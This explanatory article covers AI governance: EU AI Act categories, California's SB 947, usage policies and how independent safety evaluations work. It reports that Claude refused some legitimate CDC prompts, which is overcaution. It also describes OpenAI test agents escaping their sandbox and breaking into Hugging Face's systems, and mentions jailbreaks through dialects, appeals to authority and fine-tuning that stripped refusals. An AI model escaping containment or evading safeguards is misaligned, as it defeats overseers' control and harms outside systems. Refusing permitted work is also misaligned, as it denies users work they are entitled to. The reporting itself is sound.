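# Who decides what AI may be used for, and who does the safety research: companies, universities and independent evaluators

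## Two questions: what AI may be used for, and who checks that it is safe

The governance of artificial intelligence (AI) covers the rules, institutions and habits that shape how people build and use AI systems. Two recurring questions are who decides what people may use AI for, and who does the research and testing that establish whether the systems are safe. Legislatures decide on uses through laws, the companies that build AI through their contracts, and customers through their choices about where to apply a product. Companies, universities, specialist testing organizations and government bodies all do safety research and testing, but the companies that build the most capable systems do much of it themselves and largely decide who else can take part.

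A use restriction is a rule that forbids or sets conditions on a particular use of an AI system. Safety research is the study of how AI systems fail or cause harm and how to prevent it. One of its main tools is evaluation, which means testing what a model can do, how it behaves or whether its safeguards work.

### Models, systems and uses

A model is a very large set of numbers, produced by training, that turns an input into an output. A language model takes in text and answers or continues it. A system is the software built around a model, with instructions, data, filters and a user interface. A use is what a person or organization does with the system in a particular setting.

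In hiring, for example, a language model can summarize a CV. A software company uses the model to build a recruitment tool that scores and sorts applications, and an employer rejects an applicant because of a low score. The applicant sees only the rejection, not its cause. The model may have picked up a bias from its training text, the software company may have chosen poor scoring criteria, or the employer may have told its staff to ignore everyone below the top twenty.

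A rule or a test has to specify the level it applies to. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same model might screen job applicants and draft emails, and that only the screening may need an outside check. It proposes tying every finding to a specific version, purpose and setting, so that a good result in one workplace does not count as clearance in another. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole system or company from a test of one component.

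*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) describes New York City's law on automated hiring tools, Local Law 144, which calls for an independent audit of a tool's "impact ratio". This is the rate at which the tool selects members of one group, divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. Tests for employment discrimination generally look for ratios below 0.8. The audit tests a particular use of AI, and its result can't be worked out from the language model alone because it depends on who applied and where the employer set the cut-off.

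Testing closer to real use makes the results harder to interpret. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, explained in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that each step outward, from a model to a system to several interacting agents, adds sources of variation. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision.)

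### The actors and what each controls

A developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains an AI model and offers it to others. A deployer uses an AI system for a particular purpose, as the employer does in the hiring example. Many organizations are both. Much of the debate concerns developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Brundage and colleagues count a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the state of the art.

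| Actor | What it controls | What it often lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | The model, its training records and safeguards, contract terms, outsiders' access | Evidence of what happens in each customer's setting |
| Deployers | The choice of use, staff procedures, operating logs, complaint records | Knowledge of how the developer built and tested the model |
| Universities | Their research questions, methods and publications | Computing power and access to unreleased models |
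| Independent evaluators | The design of their tests and their judgment of the results | Time, stable income and any right to access |
| Funders | Which outside researchers can start work and keep going | Direct sight of the systems under study |
| Governments | Laws, enforcement, public purchasing, public testing bodies | Enough technical staff to follow every developer |

The split in knowledge between developers and deployers causes practical problems. Kalkar and colleagues cite the case of Michigan's unemployment insurance agency, which relied on a supplier, FAST Enterprises, to answer requests for data about an algorithmic system the agency used. When the state's auditor general asked for such data, the agency failed to provide complete data on time, and later audits suffered. In many other settings, nobody recorded what happened after deployment.

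University researchers can choose their own questions, but many of them study AI with computing credits or model access that companies grant. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) draws on the scholar Meredith Whittaker's argument that this dependence puts pressure on researchers even when nobody censors them, because they might lose future access if their findings are unwelcome. Philanthropic foundations have paid for some of the work outside companies, but Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes that support as unpredictable and too small to sustain a field of independent testers.

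### Why the two questions belong together

Lawmakers who want to forbid or limit a use of AI need evidence that it does harm, or plausibly could. Once the rule exists, somebody has to gather evidence on whether people comply with it. For the recruitment tool, an inspector would need the employer's selection records to calculate the impact ratio, and then information from the software company and the model's developer to explain a bad ratio. For more dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, testers may want to try a version of the model without safeguards, to see what it could do if somebody got around them. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, only the developer can supply that version.

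The company that would lose business from a restriction often holds the facts that would justify the restriction. Kalkar and colleagues say frontier developers largely control what gets tested, who tests it, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results. One remedy they propose is to let evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a valid outcome, so that a company gains nothing by withholding information.

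The matter became urgent in 2026, when developers' own agents reached real outside systems without authorization. In the best-known case, agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their restricted environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, then investigated on site. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) traces incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic to weak monitoring and containment inside the companies, which no outsider had previously examined in any depth. The usual controls were of little use. A usage policy sets contract terms for what customers may do with a model, but these agents were working for the developer. Most outside evaluations had tested models through an external interface before release, which reveals little about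 how a developer supervises the agents it runs in-house.

### First-, second- and third-party testing

First-party testing is a developer's testing of its own model or system. The argument for it is that nobody knows the model better. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that some developers claim their expertise lets them get stronger performance out of a model, for example through skilled prompting, which matters when testing for the worst it could do. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, accordingly treats outside assessment as a complement to the work of internal teams. The argument against relying on first-party testing is that a company has a conflict of interest when it must judge whether its product is too risky to release but also wants to release it. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their questions or sign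 off early to meet a launch date.

Second-party testing is done by someone with a contractual tie to the developer: a security firm the developer hires, a business partner, or a customer checking what it is buying. Third-party testing is done by a more independent outsider. *FLARE-AI* (2026) credits third parties with broader expertise, freedom from conflicts of interest and quick responses to new problems. The Gender Shades investigation, an outside test that Bogen discusses, compared how accurately face-analysis tools identified gender for people of different skin tones. The researchers say their focus on that one measure pushed three major providers to reduce the disparities substantially.

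Bogen notes that the distinction between second and third parties is blurry. A nonprofit that signs a confidentiality agreement to see an unreleased model has a contract with the developer, but it may take no money from the developer and answer to nobody there. The label "third party" leaves out details that readers need to decide whether to trust the nonprofit's report.

### Five parts of independence

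Bogen, Kalkar and colleagues, and Adan and colleagues each break independence down differently. Together they cover five points that a reader can check separately for any evaluation: who selects the evaluator, who pays, who sets the scope, who grants access and who controls publication.

Who chooses the evaluator matters because a developer that can pick its evaluator can pick a different one next time. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee. NPR reported that Accenture already had a separate arrangement with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. Accenture therefore has business it could lose if it displeases Anthropic, though this does not show that it will be lenient.

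An evaluator can benefit from AI companies without being paid by them. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, but it has disclosed that free use of their products and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Similarly, Adan and colleagues classify a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as the grant runs, but credits from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's control.

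Scope is the choice of which systems and which questions an evaluation includes. The time available often determines scope. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the model Astra before its release. NPR reports that it got four, and SecureBio cut back what it tested. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

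Access to a model determines which of the planned tests evaluators can run. Some tests require only querying the model and reading its answers, while others require access to its internal workings, training records or the developer's staff. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and found that evaluators who controlled a test's design, but not the computing power, data, funding and model access behind it, were never more than partly independent. They saw a similar division of labor in a 2025 exercise in which national AI safety institutes jointly tested AI agents. Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record that Kenya ran the models itself.

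The last point is editorial control, the power to approve, change or block what an evaluator publishes. Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing and publication of the results. Charnock and colleagues recommend leaving editorial control with the evaluator. The developer could remove only sensitive information, and the evaluator would tell readers whether the cuts affect its conclusions.

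An evaluator can do well on one point and badly on another. For example, it may be free to publish whatever it likes but unable to repeat its test on the next model because its credits have run out. Independence also doesn't make a test accurate. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is hard to ensure that results hold outside the settings in which researchers tested the model. Evaluators inside and outside companies both face this problem.

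### Self-regulation, co-regulation and state regulation

The same questions of control apply to the rules themselves. Under self-regulation, companies write their own rules and no government enforces them. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), enforcement then depends on reputation, contracts and pressure between companies. The voluntary accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is an example of self-regulation.

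Under co-regulation, industry writes or applies rules under public supervision. The European Union's AI Act partly works this way. The Act sets general requirements, and industry helps write the technical standards and codes of practice that turn them into concrete duties. Public authorities then enforce those duties. For example, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies that sign the code for general-purpose models must keep documentation on each model for at least ten years after its release and supply it on request to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models. Involving industry in writing the rules draws on its technical knowledge, but it also makes the law depend on industry's work. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) identifies late technical standards as a key reason the Act's duties for high-risk systems were delayed, and finds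 that companies keep significant discretion in interpreting their obligations.

*Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) quotes the sociologist Philip Selznick's classic definition of state regulation as sustained control by a public agency over activities that a community values. The state makes and enforces the rules, but it does not have to do the testing itself. For example, a 2026 Illinois law requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028.

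More often, public rules leave the checking to the company. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions and found that 90 provide for self-assessment, while 30 allow for an independent third party. Some offer a choice and count in both groups. The independent checks clustered in financial supervision and data protection, where regulators were already used to requiring them. In the United Arab Emirates, the strongest evaluation duties come from the central bank, which requires financial institutions to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year.

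## How laws sort AI uses into banned, regulated and free

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 1, 2024, sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. It bans a short list of practices, allows a longer list of high-risk uses if companies meet specific requirements, requires openness about AI in some other cases, and leaves everything else alone. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, later moved several of the Act's deadlines and added two bans.

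The Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. In the recruitment example, the software company that sells the scoring tool is the system's provider. The developer of the underlying language model is a model provider and has separate duties.

### The AI Act as a decision procedure

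To find out which rules apply, a company first checks whether its software counts as an AI system, and then what the system is for. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* bases this purpose on what the provider specifies. Instructions, sales material and technical documents all count as evidence.

The company then checks the purpose against Article 5, the list of prohibited practices. The original list has eight entries:

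- manipulating people through subliminal or deceptive techniques
- exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability
- social scoring
- predicting crimes from a person's profile alone
- building face recognition databases by untargeted scraping
- inferring emotions at work or in education
- inferring sensitive traits, such as religion, from biometric data
- live biometric identification by police in public spaces, with some exceptions

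Most of these bans are narrow. The guide *EU AI Act prohibited practices* lists four conditions that must all hold for the ban on police use to apply: the identification happens in real time, at a distance, in a public space and for law enforcement. Police who run face recognition on last week's recordings fall outside the ban, though the Act treats that use as high-risk.

The Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban covers deployers only when they use a system for that purpose. A provider may not sell a system intended for that purpose, or a general image generator that lacks adequate safeguards if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible. According to the recitals, which explain how to read the law, the ban on child abuse material should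 not prevent legitimate testing of whether a system complies.

If Article 5 does not apply, the company checks whether the system is high-risk under either of two routes in Article 6. The first covers products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. The second covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III, in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration and justice.

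A system on the Annex III list can be exempt from the high-risk class under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task or improves work that a person has already finished. A system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate them automatically, never qualifies for the exemption. A provider that relies on the exemption must write down its reasoning before launch and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register. The provider makes the initial judgment alone, but authorities can ask to see the written reasoning.

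Article 50 adds transparency duties, which can apply to both high-risk and ordinary systems. Providers must ensure that chatbots tell people they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, and must mark synthetic content in a machine-readable way. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. A use that is not banned, high-risk or subject to these transparency duties is free under the Act, apart from a general duty on companies to support their staff's understanding of AI.

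Borderline cases depend heavily on interpretation. The Act required the European Commission to publish guidance on high-risk classification by February 2026, but the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) came out only in May. Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems* (2026) notes that the Commission took comments until June 23 and that even a final version will not bind the courts.

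### What a high-risk classification requires

Most of the work falls on the provider. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists the main duties: a risk management system, a quality management system, technical documentation, automatic logging, human oversight, accuracy and a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on the market. The provider's training and test data must also meet quality criteria.

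For most uses on the Annex III list, the provider does this check itself. The Omnibus states that outside assessment bodies currently have a role on that list only for biometric systems. A company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants therefore certifies its own product, and nobody outside the company sees the paperwork unless an authority asks for it.

The deployer's duties concern daily operation. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it runs and keep its logs for at least six months. They must report risks and incidents to the provider and the authorities. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives that the system is in use, and deployers must also tell people when AI assists in decisions about them.

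These duties set a minimum level of protection for workers. The amended Act lets member states keep or adopt laws that protect workers better, as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### One model, three uses

Suppose an employer uses the same language model to draft emails, rank job applicants and infer how its employees feel.

Drafting emails is not on the Article 5 list or in Annex III, so the employer needs no assessment, registration or special oversight. The provider of the email tool may still have to make it mark its text as AI-generated in a machine-readable format. Article 50 exempts tools from this requirement if they only assist with standard editing, such as correcting grammar.

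Ranking applicants is legal but high-risk, because Annex III lists filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The provider can't use the exemption for minor tasks, since ranking applicants involves profiling them. If the employer bought a finished recruitment tool, the software company has the provider's duties. If the employer set up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants, Article 25 makes the employer the provider, with the required documentation and testing duties.

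The EU AI Act bans the use of AI to infer emotions at work. Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025) quotes the one exception, for systems intended for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices or typing rhythm, but not from the content of written text. An employer that runs a model over video calls to find unhappy staff therefore breaks the law, but running it over the wording of their messages probably doesn't break this ban. Using the results to monitor or evaluate workers is still a high-risk use under Annex III.

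The legal category also depends on who is being observed. A call center that analyzes its customers' voices for anger is using a high-risk system, but it breaches Article 5 if it uses the same software on its own agents.

### Timetable and fines

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The eight original bans |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
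| August 2, 2026 | Most remaining rules, including the transparency duties |
| December 2, 2026 | The two new bans; marking of synthetic content by systems already on the market before August 2, 2026 |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses such as recruitment (originally August 2, 2026) |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (originally August 2, 2027) |

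The European Union attributed the delay to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up the authorities and assessment bodies that the Act relies on. Until December 2027, an applicant rejected by a ranking tool can rely on data protection and discrimination law but not on the Act's high-risk duties.

Some systems will stay outside those duties for longer. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply comes under them only if its design changes significantly afterward. A provider that has lawfully sold one unit before that date can keep selling the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The bans have no such grace period.

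The compliance guide *Prohibited AI Practice* gives the maximum fine for a banned practice as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Large companies face the higher of the two, so one with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the limit is the lower figure. The Omnibus extends that relief to somewhat larger companies, called small mid-caps, but only for breaches less serious than banned practices.

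### Three other designs

The AI Act mostly allows anyone to use AI for any purpose the law does not forbid, subject to conditions for sensitive uses. Under medical device law, by contrast, a manufacturer may not sell a device until it has shown that the device meets safety and performance requirements. For all but the lowest-risk devices in the EU, this usually means obtaining a certificate from a notified body, an assessment organization that a national authority has designated. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions generally needs this certificate.

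The AI Act builds on this system. The European Commission sets out two conditions for products: the AI is a safety component of a regulated product or is one itself, and the product must undergo third-party conformity assessment. Software that looks for tumors in scans normally meets both. The notified body then checks the AI Act's requirements as part of the medical assessment. Some other product laws let manufacturers that follow official standards skip the outside body, and the Omnibus confirms that they keep this choice when they add AI.

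The argument for requiring approval before use is that it puts the burden of proof on the seller, which has the evidence. An authority that doubts a product can withhold permission without waiting for someone to get hurt. But approval adds delay and expense, even for products that would have been harmless. It also requires a defined purpose to test against. An AI that reads medical scans has one, and its error rate can be compared with the known rates for human radiologists, but it is hard to say what test a chatbot would have to pass before people could ask it anything they liked.

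California has taken a much narrower approach. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947 on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027. The law forbids employers from relying solely on an automated decision system when they discipline or fire somebody (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). If an employer relies primarily on the system's output, a human must corroborate the decision with the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. If the human can't corroborate the output or finds it misleading, the employer may not use it. The employee gets a written notice and can ask for a description of the data involved. If an employee or official shows that an employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it followed the rules or didn't rely primarily on the system.

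The law is narrow because Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2025, which also covered hiring and promotion. HR Dive quotes his objection that it put notification duties on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". Fisher Phillips' *California governor vetoes No Robo Bosses Act* explains that the bill did not separate high-risk tools, such as AI-driven discipline, from scheduling software. The 2026 bill also became narrower as it moved through the legislature. Earlier versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) gave workers a copy of 12 months of their data and, for a time, a right to sue for damages. The final law instead gives employees a description of the data and leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

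*Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, called the bill the first of its kind in the United States. The bill does not cover hiring, so it does not help rejected job applicants. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, so an employer that unlawfully fired 40 people would owe $20,000 if each firing counted once, though a court could add punitive damages and legal fees. The bill's advantage is that an employer can comply without knowing how the model works. The employer needs a person to look at the evidence about the employee, most of which is already in its files.

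China regulates some AI by type of service. Its rules on human-like AI interaction services, which took effect on July 15, 2026, cover products such as companion chatbots, which imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. Under the draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025, providers were to remind users that they were talking to a machine and prompt them to take a break after two hours of continuous use. These duties address the risk of emotional dependence and would make little sense for a translation tool. The South China Morning Post reported in July 2026 that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents as the rules were about to take effect. Such rules are hard to apply to general assistants, which become companions when a user treats them that way.

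### Where sorting by use strains

The AI Act sorts AI systems by intended purpose, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose, and its developer could list thousands of uses or none. Because the provider's description helps define the purpose, the provider has some control over its legal position. A chatbot sold for "office productivity" does not become high-risk just because it could rank job applicants. An employer who uses it to rank them takes on the duties attached to high-risk systems, perhaps without noticing.

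An employer that becomes the provider of a high-risk system must document how the model behaves, what data went into it and where it fails, but often only the developer has that information.

The Omnibus tries to close the gap by requiring the original provider to help when somebody turns its system into a high-risk one. The provider must now hand over sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. None of this applies if the provider has clearly specified that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one. A developer can therefore avoid having to help by adding a sentence to its usage policy, and an employer that ignores the sentence takes on the provider's duties with no right to the developer's help.

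A software company that openly builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model is better placed to comply, because Article 25(4) requires a written agreement with the model's supplier that specifies the information and technical access the company needs. The Omnibus makes breaches of this duty subject to fines. Open-source suppliers are exempt from the duty, unless what they supply is a general-purpose model.

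To calculate whether a tool selects women or ethnic minorities less often, an employer has to know who belongs to which group, but EU data protection law restricts the use of some of this information, such as ethnicity. The Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems process such data to find and correct bias. The Omnibus extends this permission to deployers, where strictly necessary and under safeguards. Deployers have no duty to look for bias under this provision, so an employer can choose not to do the calculation.

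### Regulating models as well as uses

One argument for regulating models is that a single model ends up in many products. If it has a flaw, every company that builds on it inherits the flaw, and most of them can neither see nor fix it. It is cheaper and more reliable for the developer to test once than for ten thousand deployers to run worse tests on their own. Some dangers also come from uses that nobody declares. A criminal who uses a model to break into a hospital's network, for example, will not classify that use under Annex III. Only the developer, or whoever controls access to the model, can reduce that risk in advance.

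The EU accepted part of this argument when it wrote separate duties for general-purpose models into the AI Act. Providers of these models must document them, tell companies that build on them what the models can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing. Providers of those models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission can also test these models.

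Critics reply that a duty on a model burdens every use of it, and that most uses are harmless. If a developer delays a model or restricts its abilities because a few users might misuse it, people who only want help with their emails lose out too. Newsom made a similar objection to the 2025 bill, although that concerned workplace tools. Computing power is also a crude measure of danger. A small model that ranks applicants unfairly can harm thousands of people while staying far below the threshold. Kalkar and colleagues cite researchers who argue that nobody can infer safety from a model's performance in isolation.

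The objection is weaker against the EU's version than against a general licensing scheme. The strict model duties apply only to developers of the largest models, and a company that uses one to draft emails has nothing to file. That company still bears some of the burden, through the model's price and any features the developer holds back.

How well each approach works depends on what causes the harm. Testing the model alone would miss much unfair hiring, which also depends on the employer's choices. A list of permitted uses does little to stop help with hacking, which depends mostly on what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. The new ban on intimate images combines the two approaches. It forbids a specific result, but it also makes the provider answerable for what its system can foreseeably produce, whatever purpose the provider has stated.

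Regulating AI by its use works least well before a system reaches any customer. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in internal testing, and the AI Act largely exempts research and testing of systems not yet on the market or in service.

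## How developers set permitted uses by contract

A developer's usage policy can forbid uses that the law allows. Customers accept the policy when they open an account or download a model. Google has one policy for all its generative AI, while Meta put its restrictions in the license for its Llama models. A customer who violates the terms breaks a contract, and the developer can limit the customer's queries or close the account.

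Developers also publish documents that look similar but don't bind customers. A model card describes a model's intended uses but is not an enforceable contract, as Klyman notes in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024). A model behavior policy covers what the model itself should do. For example, many developers train their models to answer politely but don't forbid customers from using them to write rude letters.

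### From a clause to its effect

A consultant might want a model to write 10,000 messages, each tailored to one voter, even though the developer's usage policy forbids political campaigning. The developer has several chances to stop this, but each can fail.

The clause has to make clear whether campaigning includes, for example, a reminder to vote or a letter to a councillor about parking. Developers can't list uses that nobody has thought of, so they also add general bans. All 30 policies in Klyman's study prohibit content that breaks the law, but that ban wouldn't stop the consultant, because campaigning is usually legal.

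The developer then trains the model to refuse forbidden requests. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards the model for answers that human raters prefer. Developers may also remove unwanted material from the training data, as OpenAI did with some erotic content for GPT-4. But a request may not reveal that its purpose is forbidden. If the consultant asks for a warm letter to a retired teacher about school funding, nothing in the request shows that it is for a campaign. Klyman also cites experiments in which researchers got past safeguards by writing in uncommon dialects or appealing to authority. In other experiments, further training through a developer's own interface removed the refusals.

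Refusals also block legitimate work. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a dispute between Anthropic and the US government, describes how Claude, Anthropic's family of models, refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Once Anthropic found out, it worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

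Automated detection can catch some of what training misses. A classifier, a separate program that scores prompts or answers for signs of a forbidden use, can block a request or flag the account. Software that analyzes a whole account could detect thousands of similar letters, even if each one looks innocent, but not how the consultant uses the text afterward. Detection also requires the developer to monitor what its customers write, and Klyman warns that this could lead to privacy breaches if the developer protects the data badly.

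Many customers reach a model through a cloud company, which may then have to enforce the developer's rules as well as its own. In 2024 Amazon Web Services distributed models from seven developers, including Amazon itself. Klyman compared policies on 127 possible restrictions, counting two policies as agreeing on a restriction if both contained it or neither did. Anthropic's policy agreed with each of the other six on less than 60% of the restrictions. Klyman found little evidence that companies distributing other developers' models had built tools to enforce such different rules.

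After software flags an account, somebody has to review it. A political scientist who studies persuasion may send the same prompts as the consultant. The reviewer can ask the customer for an explanation, but the customer can lie.

Suspension ends access for only one account, so the consultant can open another or move to a developer whose policy has no such clause. A business suspended by mistake may lose a product its customers rely on. An appeal can correct the mistake, provided the developer explains what it objected to. Outsiders can't easily judge how well suspensions and appeals work because, according to Klyman, developers rarely disclose how they enforce their policies. Researchers who test a model's safeguards also risk suspension, because they have to send prompts that the policy forbids.

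Usage policies also shift responsibility from the developer to the user. Meta's Llama licenses require users to indemnify Meta against legal claims that arise from their use of the model. Klyman expects such terms to influence companies, which fear lawsuits, more than individuals. Usage policies are also poorly suited to some harms. A ban on self-harm content makes sense when applied to someone who wants to spread it online, but not to a vulnerable person who turns to a model for help.

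### What 30 policies banned in 2024

Klyman collected the policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024. He went through them line by line and listed every use that any of them banned, which produced the list of 127 restrictions. He then recorded which policies explicitly named each use. Anthropic's policy had the most restrictions, with 69, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had the fewest, with 6.

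The most common bans were on misinformation and harassment, in 26 policies each. Privacy violations, discrimination and harm to children followed with 21 each. Only nine policies mentioned political content, seven mentioned weapons and seven mentioned surveillance. Klyman suggests that misinformation ranks above child sexual abuse material because some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to assessments of harm. The counts alone don't establish this, because a general ban on illegal content already covers child sexual abuse material almost everywhere, while most misinformation is legal and needs its own clause.

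Some restrictions protect the developer's business rather than the public. Sixteen policies barred customers from using the model to build a competing service, and six others barred them from training another model on its outputs. Two Chinese developers, Baidu and DeepSeek, banned content that subverts state power, using wording from Chinese regulatory guidance.

The table compares four developers on three uses, as of April 2024. Meta stands for the developers that let people download their models.

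| Developer | Political campaigning | Surveillance | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Explicit ban | Bans some types | Explicit ban |
| Anthropic | Explicit ban | Bans some types | Explicit ban |
| Google | No explicit ban | Bans tracking or monitoring people without their consent | No explicit ban |
| Meta | No explicit ban | Not among the developers Klyman names | Explicit ban |

A policy could prohibit a use without naming it. Google's policy, for example, prohibited illegal content, which would include help with making an illegal weapon. In January 2024 OpenAI reportedly deleted a line prohibiting "military and warfare" uses to make partnerships with armed forces easier, but it kept a ban on weapons. Such a ban may be narrower than it looks because, as Klyman points out, a developer may negotiate a separate contract with a weapons manufacturer. An important customer may therefore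 have terms that differ from the standard policy, which is the only one the public sees.

Governments have mostly let developers decide what to put in their usage policies. According to Klyman, the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose these policies to the AI Office and to companies that build on the models, but it doesn't require providers to enforce them. China requires providers to act against users who break the law by warning them, limiting functions or suspending the service.

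### Why downloadable models are harder to control

When a developer hosts a model on its own servers, every request passes through a system it controls. An open-weight developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers. The developer can't monitor that use or stop it by closing an account.

A developer could still sue a user who breaks the license, but Klyman describes several legal obstacles. These licenses are a type of copyright license, and it is unclear whether copyright covers model weights. According to one legal analysis he cites, people who receive a model under such a license don't have to enforce its restrictions when they pass the model on, and the developer can't sue the next user for a violation. The restrictions also might not apply to other software that uses the model's output.

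Open-weight developers banned an average of 24.5 uses, compared with 20 for closed developers. Klyman suggests that one possible reason is that an open-weight developer loses little by adding a restriction it can't enforce. He also notes that many open-weight developers used standard licenses with a long list of bans, and that others had no usage policy and so didn't count toward the average.

These licenses can still have some effect. A bank or hospital will probably follow the terms because its lawyers want to avoid the risk of breaking them, and most individuals don't want to do what the terms forbid. More than 3,000 models on Hugging Face used Meta's Llama 2 license, so one company's list of forbidden uses spread widely. Licenses are least effective against a person who intends harm and runs the model in private.

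A closed developer can lose control in the same way if it delivers a model to a customer's own systems, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work. According to the federal district court for the Northern District of California, Claude Gov's monitoring software records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the software can't intervene. Anthropic can't directly see how the military uses the model and has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy there. The court called the policy "a purely contractual limit". The model may still refuse some requests because of its training, but otherwise Anthropic depends on the customer to honor the contract.

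### The Pentagon rejects Anthropic's terms

The most important test of a usage policy so far came when the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, refused to accept Anthropic's. The department had been using Claude Gov since March 2025, and Anthropic had given it looser terms than ordinary customers. Those terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could select and attack a target without a human decision.

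The federal court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the Pentagon considered these terms a security risk at the time. The department had cleared Anthropic to support classified projects after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That fall the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

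Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's position in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet handle lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He objected to surveillance partly because, he wrote, AI made new kinds of it possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

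Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on February 27. He said that if Anthropic did not agree by then, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label US officials normally use for companies tied to foreign adversaries. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats conflict, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is essential. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

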